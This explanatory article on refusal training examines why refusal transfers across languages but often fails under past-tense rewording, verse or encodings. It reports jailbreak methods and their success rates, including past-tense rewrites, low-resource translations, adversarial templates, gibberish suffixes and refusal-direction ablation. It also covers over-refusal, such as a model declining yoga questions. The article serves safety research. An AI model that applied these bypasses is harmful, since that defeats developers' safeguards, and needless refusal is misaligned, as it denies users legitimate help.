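# Why refusal transfers across natural languages better than across tense, style and encodings

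## How models learn to refuse, and the proposed explanation

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn such a model into a chat assistant in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. During post-training, it learns to follow instructions and behave as its developers want. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud.

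A request's surface form (its language, tense, style or characters) can change while what it asks for stays much the same, and refusal training covers only a few of the possible forms. Refusal transfers when a model also refuses requests in forms that the training covered little or not at all. Models often still refuse a harmful request after translation into a widely written language, but many answer it when it is rewritten in the past tense or as verse, and some encodings may leave a model unable to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. One explanation, proposed in 2024, attributes the difference to how the model represents each form internally.

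### One request in five forms

A harmless request is enough to see what each change does.

| Surface form | The request | What stays | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, present tense | How do I boil an egg? | – | – |
| French | Comment faire bouillir un œuf ? | The question | Every word |
| Past tense | How did people boil eggs? | Most of the words | The time, and who is boiling |
| Verse | Come, teach me, cook, before I beg, / the proper way to boil an egg. | The question | Style, word order, tone |
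| Base64 | SG93IGRvIEkgYm9pbCBhbiBlZ2c/ | The exact text, once decoded | Every visible character |

Refusal-trained models tend to refuse the French version but answer the past-tense one, even though the past-tense version is worded almost the same as the original and the French shares no words with it. A filter that looked for particular English words would catch the past-tense version and miss the French.

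Putting a request in the past tense, unlike translating it, changes its literal meaning. It becomes a question about history, which a brief reply such as "in a pot over a fire" could fairly answer, although most full answers would still contain the method. Base64 encodes every three bytes of data as four characters from a fixed set of 64. Anyone with a decoder can recover the exact request, but none of its words are visible in the encoded text.

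### Teaching refusal by example

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the standard loss, the quantity that training drives down. For one prompt and one answer it is

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the example answer, and p is the probability the model gives each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The training set mixes ordinary prompts and helpful answers with harmful prompts and refusals. The formula has no term for harm. Training makes refusals more probable after certain prompts, and the model has to infer from those prompts which requests to decline. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, an overview of a method that teaches models the text of the safety rules directly, lists this indirect learning as one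 cause of both harmful answers and needless refusals.

Preference training works with pairs of answers to the same prompt. For a harmful prompt, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one helps with the request. In direct preference optimisation, a common variant, the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β [ log (p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log (p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, p₀ the model's probabilities before this stage began, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant that governs how far the model may drift from its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons less directly: a separate reward model learns from them and then scores new answers as the chat model produces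 them.

Either people or a model can write the refusals. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared human-written refusals with ones the developers' own model wrote when its system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, led it to decline. The developers adopted the model-written refusals.

Safety examples make up a small part of the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training recipe of an open model family. For the Instruct models, three safety datasets supply 5% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning (110,295 of about 2.15 million) and 10% of the prompts for preference training (26,671 of about 260,000). The share of refusals is lower, since at least one of the three datasets also contains harmless prompts.

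In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones and found that 500 to 1,000 were enough to cut harmful answers substantially. With 2,000, the model refused more than half of a set of 50 harmless prompts that sounded alarming, such as questions about killing weeds. This problem, called over-refusal, limits how far developers can close gaps by adding more refusal examples. The same experiments gave an early sign that the surface form of a request matters. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I …?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to …") more often than models trained to refuse harmful instructions.

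Open safety data is also mostly English. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) attribute this partly to well-aligned models, which often refuse to translate or adapt harmful prompts, so developers struggle to produce non-English data automatically. They also found that refusal carries over to other languages unevenly. Some models failed more often after translation, but Llama 3.3 70B failed most often in English.

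No training set can contain every wording of every harmful request. As Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), models therefore have to learn to refuse by generalising from a few examples of each kind of harm.

OpenAI has since moved away from training on refusal alone. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method, used for GPT-5, that grades the answer instead of classifying the request. The reward is h × s, where h is the answer's helpfulness and s is its compliance with the safety policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A clear violation gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers a safe alternative can still score well. They argue against the older method partly because it is sensitive to wording. The refusal-trained model o3 refused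 one request for technical details but fully answered another that asked for the same details with less sign of bad intent. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested models from before this change.

### Looking inside a model

The proposed explanation concerns what happens between the prompt and the answer. Current language models are mostly transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. The vector starts out as a representation of the token alone, and each layer adds its own output to it:

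x (next layer) = x + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

The values that this vector takes on a given prompt are activations, and one can treat them as the coordinates of a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Many researchers hypothesise that models represent concepts as directions in that space, so that a point further along a certain direction expresses the concept more strongly. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way:

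cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they carry information about some property. It computes w · x + b, where x is the activation vector and w and b are fitted to labelled examples. If the result is above zero, the probe classifies the property as present. A probe that can tell past-tense prompts from present-tense ones shows that the activations carry information about tense, but not that the model uses that information when it refuses. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and observe how the model's behavior changes, if at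 all.

They often find the direction to change by a difference of means. They run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations of each set at one layer and one token position, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

With r̂ for the same vector scaled to length 1, the two standard interventions are

steering: x′ = x + α r̂

ablation: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

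Steering moves the activation by α along the direction. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. For example, if x = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), the cosine similarity between them is 0.6. Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4).

### A single direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied these tools to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference of means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each template token between the user's text and the reply. They then used another 32 prompts of each kind to choose one of these vectors per model. The chosen vector had to stop refusals when ablated and cause them when added, while changing other behaviour as little as possible.

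Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the one direction at every layer and position largely disabled that refusal. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused because yoga could be dangerous. The models otherwise changed little. When Arditi and colleagues built the ablation permanently into the weights of Llama-3 70B, its score on the knowledge test MMLU went from 79.9 to 79.8. However, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, dropped consistently across models.

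One smaller experiment bears more directly on surface form. Adding certain strings of apparent gibberish to a harmful request can defeat refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested one such string in Qwen 1.8B and found that it lowered the cosine similarity between the last token's activations and the refusal direction to roughly the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The harmful words were all still in the prompt, but the attention heads (parallel units within a layer's attention) that contribute most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from those words to the added string. The experiment covered only one string and one model, but it shows how a change that leaves the request intact could keep the refusal signal from forming.

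Models generally refuse harmful prompts, so the method's difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts may mix the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. Later researchers extracted a separate harmfulness direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same formulas but sorts prompts by whether the model refused them. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof rather than a careful study of how best to extract the direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, notes that they demonstrated it in English. The result therefore does not by itself establish anything about translations.

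Later work has complicated this picture, but the basic effect remains. *Minionese* cites a 2025 finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that families of directions can mediate refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance and found typical cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 between them in Gemma 2 9B. Yet steering along any of them produced almost the same trade-off between correct and needless refusals. Ablation was more selective. When the safety direction was removed, safety refusals collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities.

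The refusal direction also depends on how developers train the model, even when the training data is similar. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse, using three methods: plain supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written-out reasoning about safety, and a form of preference training. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods. The directions from plain fine-tuning and preference training were closer to each other than to the direction from fine-tuning on reasoning.

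### The explanation in four premises

Andriushchenko and Flammarion started from behaviour. Rewriting harmful requests in the past tense, with twenty tries at each, raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 88%. To account for the contrast with translation they proposed an explanation that rests on four premises:

1. Refusal training carries over to languages other than the one it used.
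2. It does so because translations of a sentence share an internal representation.
3. Past-tense and present-tense versions of a request have distinct representations.
4. Refusal training affects only the representations to which developers apply it.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion leave the fourth claim mostly implicit, but their argument needs it, because distinct representations would be no obstacle if training generalized further. They offered the explanation as a hypothesis and measured only the models' answers, not their activations.

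The support for the premises is uneven. For the first, Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite two studies from 2024. Dang and colleagues observed that RLHF generalises from English to other languages. Li, Yong and Bach studied preference tuning against toxic text, which is close to refusal but not the same, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion treat it as evidence about refusal training. They also acknowledge an exception for low-resource languages, those with little text in the training data, where refusal training fails. For the second premise, they cite Wendler and colleagues (2024), who argued that models pretrained mainly on English tend to map other languages to English internally. If so, refusal examples in English act on much the same representation that a request in French would reach.

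The third premise is weaker. Andriushchenko and Flammarion write that different tenses "necessarily require distinct representations". In one sense this must be true, because a model that could not tell past from present would get many questions wrong. But a model's activations must also distinguish between languages, because it normally answers a French question in French. A difference in representation therefore cannot by itself explain why changing the tense defeats refusal and changing the language does not. The premise can explain this only if it means that tense alters the part of the representation on which refusal depends, and that a change of language mostly leaves that part alone.

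Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests paired with refusals, and the model then also refused past-tense versions of harmful requests that were not in the training data. The fourth premise predicts this result, but one would also expect it if the model had recognised the harm all along and only needed to learn that a question about the past can call for refusal.

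The explanation is harder to apply to encodings. Andriushchenko and Flammarion hold that refusal generalises to other languages and to "some input encodings", which they do not name, but also list Base64 and leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits, among the known ways around refusal training. On their premises, an encoding in which refusal holds should produce a representation similar to that of the plain text. Where refusal fails, the model may have decoded the request into a different representation, or may not have decoded it at all. Only the first of these resembles what they suppose about tense. Their argument does not cover verse, and extending it to verse means assuming that a poem also moves a request away from the representations that refusal training changed.

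## How often refusal fails in each form

Researchers can test the first premise, that refusal training carries over to other languages, without looking inside a model. They make the same harmful requests in English and several other languages, then compare how many the model answers in each. They also need to test changes of tense in the same way, because there is a difference to explain only if changing the tense defeats refusal more often than translation does.

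### Two ways to count

Studies of translation usually report a compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The closer this rate stays to the English one, the better refusal transfers. Studies of deliberate attacks more often report an attack success rate, the share of requests for which at least one try gets an answer that a judge, usually another language model, rates as harmful. If a model gives harmful answers to 5 of 100 requests on the first try and to 15 more on later tries, its first-try compliance rate is 5% and its attack success rate is 20%.

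In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound. A rate depends on which requests the researchers chose, what their judge counted as success, and how they combined repeated tries. They suggest that comparing rates that differ in these respects is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

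The choice of requests alone can double the rate of unsafe answers. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in Korean on two standard sets of harmful requests. It gave unsafe answers to 19% of the requests in AdvBench and 42.5% of those in HarmBench. GPT-4o's rate was below 1% on AdvBench in all ten languages tested, and between 3 and 8% on HarmBench.

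### Harmful requests in translation

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages. They tested three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They translated the answers back into English and used the WildGuard classifier to determine whether each one complied.

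The models refused almost as reliably in German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian and Russian as in English. Llama complied with 1.9% of requests in English and at most 3.8% in these six languages, and Gemma with 0.4% and at most 2.6%. Qwen complied more often in all seven, with 9.6% in English and up to 16.1% in Dutch. Llama complied much more often in Chinese (11.9%), Japanese (25.0%) and Korean (29.2%). Gemma stayed below 8% in every language except Yoruba, a low-resource language in which all three models complied with most requests (Llama 82.9%, Qwen 74.0% and Gemma 56.6%).

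Japanese and Korean are widely written, so the amount of text in a language does not alone determine whether refusal holds there. Model size does not alone determine it either. On HarmBench, Atil and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B gave unsafe answers to 13.5% of requests in English and 49.5% in Telugu. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at or below 8% in all ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's exception for low-resource languages therefore applies to only some models.

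A model can also refuse plain requests in a language and still be easier to jailbreak in that language than in English. When Atil and colleagues wrapped each request in a fixed adversarial template, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose to 15% in English and 82% in Bengali. With the same template, Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 0% in English and 45% in Chinese. A second attack, which rewrote the requests in formal logic, drew unsafe answers from GPT-4o at similar rates in English (61%) and Bengali (63%). Low compliance with plain translations is therefore evidence that refusal has transferred, but not that it is as robust as in English.

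*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. It covered 16 models from five families, each at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages, which produced 1.9 million answers. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%.

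GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the older studies would suggest. But 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English, including all those of xAI's Grok, whose answers were unsafe on average 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali only because it misunderstood the requests, and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of its answers in low-resource languages. On a second set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations also did worst in English. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B failed most in English too.

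Zhang and colleagues offer no mechanism for this finding. It is consistent with the premise, since refusal clearly transfers to the other languages, but it contradicts a simple version in which refusal is strongest in English, the main training language, and weaker in others.

To separate the possible reasons for a failure, they borrowed a method from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates pupils' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. For one model, one request and one language, they set

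P(safe answer) = σ( α [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The first bracket describes the model, with θ as its overall robustness and δ as the adjustment for the language. The second describes the request, with β as its difficulty in English, γ as the general difficulty of the language, and τ as any extra difficulty this request has in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, and if refusal carried over perfectly they would be close to zero in every language. But τ outweighed the general effect of the language for 44% of requests in Javanese, 34% in Swahili, and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to involve physical harms such as theft and weapons, while abstract harms such as discrimination had smaller gaps.

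Poor translation explains a few of these gaps. Native speakers rated 945 translated requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found notable problems, or worse, in 11% of them. One translator had turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up, which a model has no reason to refuse. Across the whole set, though, translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 English originals as harmless or mostly harmless, so refusing them counted as safe behavior when it was over-refusal.

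Model judges make more errors in some languages than in others. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI institutes of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. In every language, the share of acceptable answers stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. But human annotators disagreed with the model judge on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the judge had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. Compliance rates measured by a model judge may therefore be too low, and more so in Japanese than in English.

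### Past and future tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 100 harmful requests from ten categories. For each request, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 20 past-tense versions, and the model under test answered every version. The attack counted as successful on a request if the judge model found at least one of the 20 answers harmful. They repeated the experiment with the future tense. The table gives attack success rates for seven of their ten models. GPT-4 was the judge except in the column that names Llama-3 70B.

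| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, Llama-3 70B as judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

Past-tense requests get past refusal far more often than direct requests under every judge, but the measured rate depends on the judge. With Llama-3 70B as judge, the success rate of past-tense requests drops from 88% to 65% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A third judge, which uses simple rules, gives 61% for Claude. Its figures deserve the least weight because it also counted 34% of GPT-4o mini's replies to direct requests as successful attacks, while the two model judges counted 1%.

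Requests in the future tense succeeded less often than those in the past tense on every model, but the gap varied. The success rate fell from 53% to 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 74% to 59% on Gemma 2 9B. Moving a request out of the present tense is therefore not enough to produce the full effect, and on Claude it has little effect unless the request moves into the past.

Success rates also varied with the kind of harm. For most models, past-tense requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm succeeded almost every time, while requests for harassment, disinformation or sexual content succeeded less often. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more telltale words, which are enough to trigger a refusal in any tense. Atil and colleagues found part of the same pattern in translation, where models usually resisted requests for harassment but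 not those for cybercrime. However, misinformation was among the categories where models resisted less well in translation.

Past-tense requests also more often got past a separate filter that screened requests before they reached OpenAI's o1 models. The filter blocked 78% of the present-tense requests and 27% of the past-tense ones. Even when the judge counted a past-tense request as a success, the o1 models often gave generic information that would have been less useful to an attacker.

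### What twenty tries add

Twenty tries give an attacker twenty chances, so repetition accounts for part of the 88%. If a single try at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

On GPT-4o, 57% of the past-tense requests succeeded on the first try. If every request had a 57% chance of success on each try, the rate after 20 tries would be 1 − 0.43²⁰, or almost exactly 100%. The actual rate was 88%. The other 12 of the 100 requests failed in all 20 versions, so the chance of success must vary greatly between requests.

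A simple mixture of two groups reproduces both figures. If 88 of 100 requests had a p of 0.65 and the other 12 had a p of zero, the rate would be 57% after one try, 77% after two, 87% after five and 88% after twenty. The measured rates often began to level off only after about ten tries, so some requests probably have a p between zero and 0.65.

A model that refuses a request 20 times may still answer it on a later try. If each try has a 0.1 probability of getting a harmful answer, all 20 will fail about 12% of the time. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion allowed 100 tries for each of 50 AdvBench requests, GPT-4o eventually gave a harmful answer to every request.

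The rate after many tries thus depends on both the average chance of success and how the chances vary across requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues increased the randomness of the model's answers in a test on 100 harmful requests, the average one-try rate stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, but the distribution of success chances across requests changed greatly. The first-try rates, 57% in the past tense and 1% for a direct request, are a better measure of the effect of tense itself.

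### The same models under both changes

When each request was tried once, GPT-4o answered 57% of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense requests and 3 to 8% of Atil and colleagues' translated ones. The two teams used different requests and judges, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 points, because GPT-4o answered similar shares of their direct English requests, 1% and 4%.

*ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) repeated the past-tense experiment on four open models as part of work on a defence against the attack. Three of the four are the models that Wang and colleagues tested in translation.

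| Form of the request | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, direct | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |
| English, past tense | 42% | 51% | 38% |

In all three models, the past-tense rate is well above the French and German rates, somewhat above the Korean rate and below the Yoruba rate. But the last row is not directly comparable with the others. Wang and colleagues used 572 requests and had WildGuard classify whether the model had complied. Park and colleagues used the 100 requests from the 2024 study and had GPT-4.1 score each answer from 1 to 10, counting only a 10 as a success. If anything, this stricter standard lowers the past-tense rates.

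The number of tries matters more. Park and colleagues followed the 2024 design and generated 20 past-tense versions of each request, but they do not say whether one success in 20 was enough to count as a failure of refusal. Their result for Gemma 2 9B, 38%, is about half the 74% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported for the same model and requests. The judge and the system prompt had changed, and the way of counting may have too.

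If one success in 20 tries was enough for a request to count as a success, the fair comparison would be with 20 tries at each translated request, which Wang and colleagues did not make. The formula for repeated tries still limits the rate they could have found. For a given average chance of success per try, the rate after 20 tries is highest if every request has the same chance, and stays at its one-try level if the same few requests succeed every time.

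For Gemma in German, 1.4% per try could therefore grow to at most 25%, below its past-tense rate of 38%. For Llama in French, 2.3% could grow to at most 37%, below its past-tense rate of 42%. But Llama's 3.5% in German could reach 51%, and Qwen's 13.5% could pass 90%. Even on this least favourable reading, the past tense gets past refusal more often than translation does for Gemma and Llama in a few well-resourced languages. For Qwen, it is unclear which works more often. For Llama in Korean, where a single try succeeds 29.2% of the time, translation may well be more effective than the past tense.

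Real rates are probably well below these limits, because some requests are much harder than others. They may be closer in low-resource languages, where Zhang and colleagues found that models more often refused a request on one run and answered it on the next.

### Later models

OpenAI (2025) removed most of these mismatches when it tested its own models and Anthropic's Claude models as its half of a joint exercise. It asked every model 60 questions that OpenAI's policies prohibit, each in about 20 variants, including translations and past-tense versions. The same automatic grader scored all the answers, and staff then read a large selection of the apparent failures.

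Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most variants but were most vulnerable to the past tense, while translation alone had little effect. The past tense worked much more consistently against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted it better than the Claude models did, and its few failures were mostly on Base64-style prompts, some translations into low-resource languages, and combinations of techniques. Under matched conditions, the contrast between tense and translation therefore appeared in four models and largely disappeared in o3.

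One possible reason is that developers had by then begun to train models to refuse past-tense requests, a method Andriushchenko and Flammarion had shown to work in GPT-3.5 Turbo. If so, o3's past-tense refusals come from direct training and are weak evidence about transfer.

It was also sometimes hard to say what counted as a failure in this exercise. In one of OpenAI's published examples, the Claude models were asked how people had promoted a prejudice in the past. They listed methods that a history textbook might also describe, and added that understanding these methods helps to counter them. OpenAI counts this as a failure, but it could also be a fair answer to a different question. Grader errors were also common, usually because the grader marked a polite redirection as compliance. These errors accounted for most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models.

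Low compliance can make refusal appear to transfer when it hasn't, because a model that can't understand a request won't give a useful answer to it. The Claude models sometimes resisted requests in Guaraní, a low-resource South American language, but OpenAI's reviewers attributed this to poor comprehension.

Safeguards can still degrade outside English, particularly in low-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The brief adds that it is unclear whether the model or the filters around it are responsible. Most multilingual safety tests cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so nearly all languages have no measured failure rate.

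### Where the premise holds

The premise holds best for the major European languages, in which most of the models refuse almost as reliably as in English. For Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Turkish, whether it holds depends on the model. For Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, it holds in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly not in the smaller open models. For Yoruba, it failed in all three models that Wang and colleagues tested.

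Even where refusal holds, these rates cannot show that it transferred from English. A model may refuse in German because its developers trained it to refuse in German. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the little safety training done outside English covers only a handful of high-resource languages. Refusal probably holds best in those same languages. The two studies that Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite are better evidence of transfer, because the researchers trained models in English and observed the effect in other languages.

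Atil and colleagues found that the more accurate a model was in a language on general tasks, the fewer unsafe answers it gave in that language, with a rank correlation of −0.70. A shared representation would explain this if refusal reaches other languages through it, since a model that understands a language poorly would also map it poorly onto the representation it shares with English. The correlation could also arise if developers put most of their safety training into the languages their models already handle well.

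## What translations of a sentence share inside a model

Refusal can transfer from English to French through a shared representation only if the model has one. Researchers have looked for one mostly with harmless text, such as single words, sums and translated paragraphs, so their results are evidence about shared representations in general rather than about refusal.

### The logit lens

The residual stream consists of numbers, not words, so it is not obvious how to tell whether a vector halfway through a model has anything to do with English. The logit lens is one simple method, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). In normal use, a model multiplies the last layer's vector h by a fixed matrix U that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

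z = U h

p(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

The logit lens applies the same two steps to the vector from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. This can work because each layer only adds to the vector, and training favours many small changes over a few large ones, so the layers tend to use the same coordinates. If each layer rotated the vector first, the model could still give the same answers, but the lens's output would be meaningless.

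In an invented example, the vocabulary has two tokens, "flower" and its Chinese equivalent "花", whose rows in U are (−1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 0). The first coordinate separates the languages, and the second stands for the concept. A middle-layer vector (−0.5, 1, 7) gives scores of 2.5 and 1.5, so the lens assigns 73% to "flower". If later layers move the vector to (1, 1, 0), the scores become 1 and 3, and "花" gets 88%. The 7 in the third coordinate affects neither score, although later layers could still use it.

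The lens therefore shows only part of what a vector contains. It also fails on some models, including the multilingual model BLOOM, for which Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found that it gave no plausible predictions, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. A newer method from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, corrects for changes of coordinates between layers, but its output is still mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the model, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

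### English words in the middle of a Chinese task

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to the three sizes of Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. Each prompt needed one obvious next word that belonged to only one language. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word for the model to translate. In another, the model repeated a Chinese word, and in a third it filled a gap in a Chinese sentence. They used 139 Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English equivalents, so that they could read the probability of each version directly from the lens. They also ran the tasks in German, French and Russian.

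When Llama 2 70B translated into Chinese, its 80 layers fell into three phases.

| Layers | What the lens gives | Wendler and colleagues' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Almost equal probabilities for all 32,000 tokens | The model assembles tokens into words and larger units of meaning |
| 41–70 | Mostly the English word | The model represents the concept |
| 71–80 | Mostly the Chinese word | The model expresses the concept in Chinese |

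The pattern was the same in the smaller models and the other languages. The main exception was the Chinese repetition task, where the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker when a language has single tokens for its words. All the Chinese words in the test were single tokens, compared with only 13% of the Russian ones.

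The middle phase can be interpreted in two ways. The model may work in English, translating its input into English and then its answer into the output language. Or it may work with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to those of other languages, because most of its training text was English.

The results in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) are closer to the first reading. With French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences, the models produced representations close to English for the words that carry most of the meaning, then translated them. Steering also worked better with vectors computed from English text than with vectors computed from text in the language in use.

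Wendler and colleagues prefer the second reading because most of the middle-layer vector does not point towards any words. They measured how closely the vector aligned with the rows of U, on a scale where a typical row scores 100%. The score stayed at about 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese became dominant. Most of the vector was like the 7 in the example above, invisible to the lens but available to later layers. The tasks were simple and ended in a single word, so they provide little evidence about how a model represents a whole request.

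Under either reading, refusal training in English would also affect how a model responds to a request in French. The two readings make different predictions for models trained on little or no English. If sharing consists of translation into English, it should disappear in those models.

### The semantic hub

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, tested whole sentences, and included models with other training mixtures. They borrow the name from a theory in neuroscience, in which one brain region combines information from the different senses. Their hypothesis is that a sentence lies closer to its translation than to an unrelated sentence in the translation's language:

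sim(M(s), M(s′)) > sim(M(s), M(u))

Here M(s) is the model's vector at the last token of sentence s, s′ is the translation, u is the unrelated sentence and sim is cosine similarity. We need u as a baseline because even unrelated sentences can have a high cosine similarity.

Wu and colleagues used 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences to compare representations inside Llama 2, Llama 3, the mainly Chinese model Baichuan-2 and the more balanced BLOOM. In all four, translations had more similar representations than unrelated sentences did, most of all in the middle layers. The region where translations of a sentence lie close together is the shared space.

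The logit lens gave different results for the three kinds of model. Llama's middle layers were closest to English words when it processed Chinese, while Baichuan-2's were closest to Chinese words when it processed English. In BLOOM no language clearly dominated, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. The lens is unreliable on BLOOM, so this result alone is weak evidence, but the similarity test does not use the lens and still found a shared space. English is therefore not necessary for sharing. The language that dominates training seems to determine which words the shared space is closest to.

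The shared space extends beyond human languages. Wu and colleagues compared sums in digits, such as "5+3", with sums in English words. The vector for "5+3" was close to the one for "five plus three", as expected, since digits and number words start out with similar vectors. But it was also closer to "two plus six" than to sums with a different total, so the model had represented the value as well as the symbols. In Python code, after a comma in a list, the vectors in Llama 2's middle layers were relatively close to the one for the English word "and", even though the next token had to be the next item in the list.

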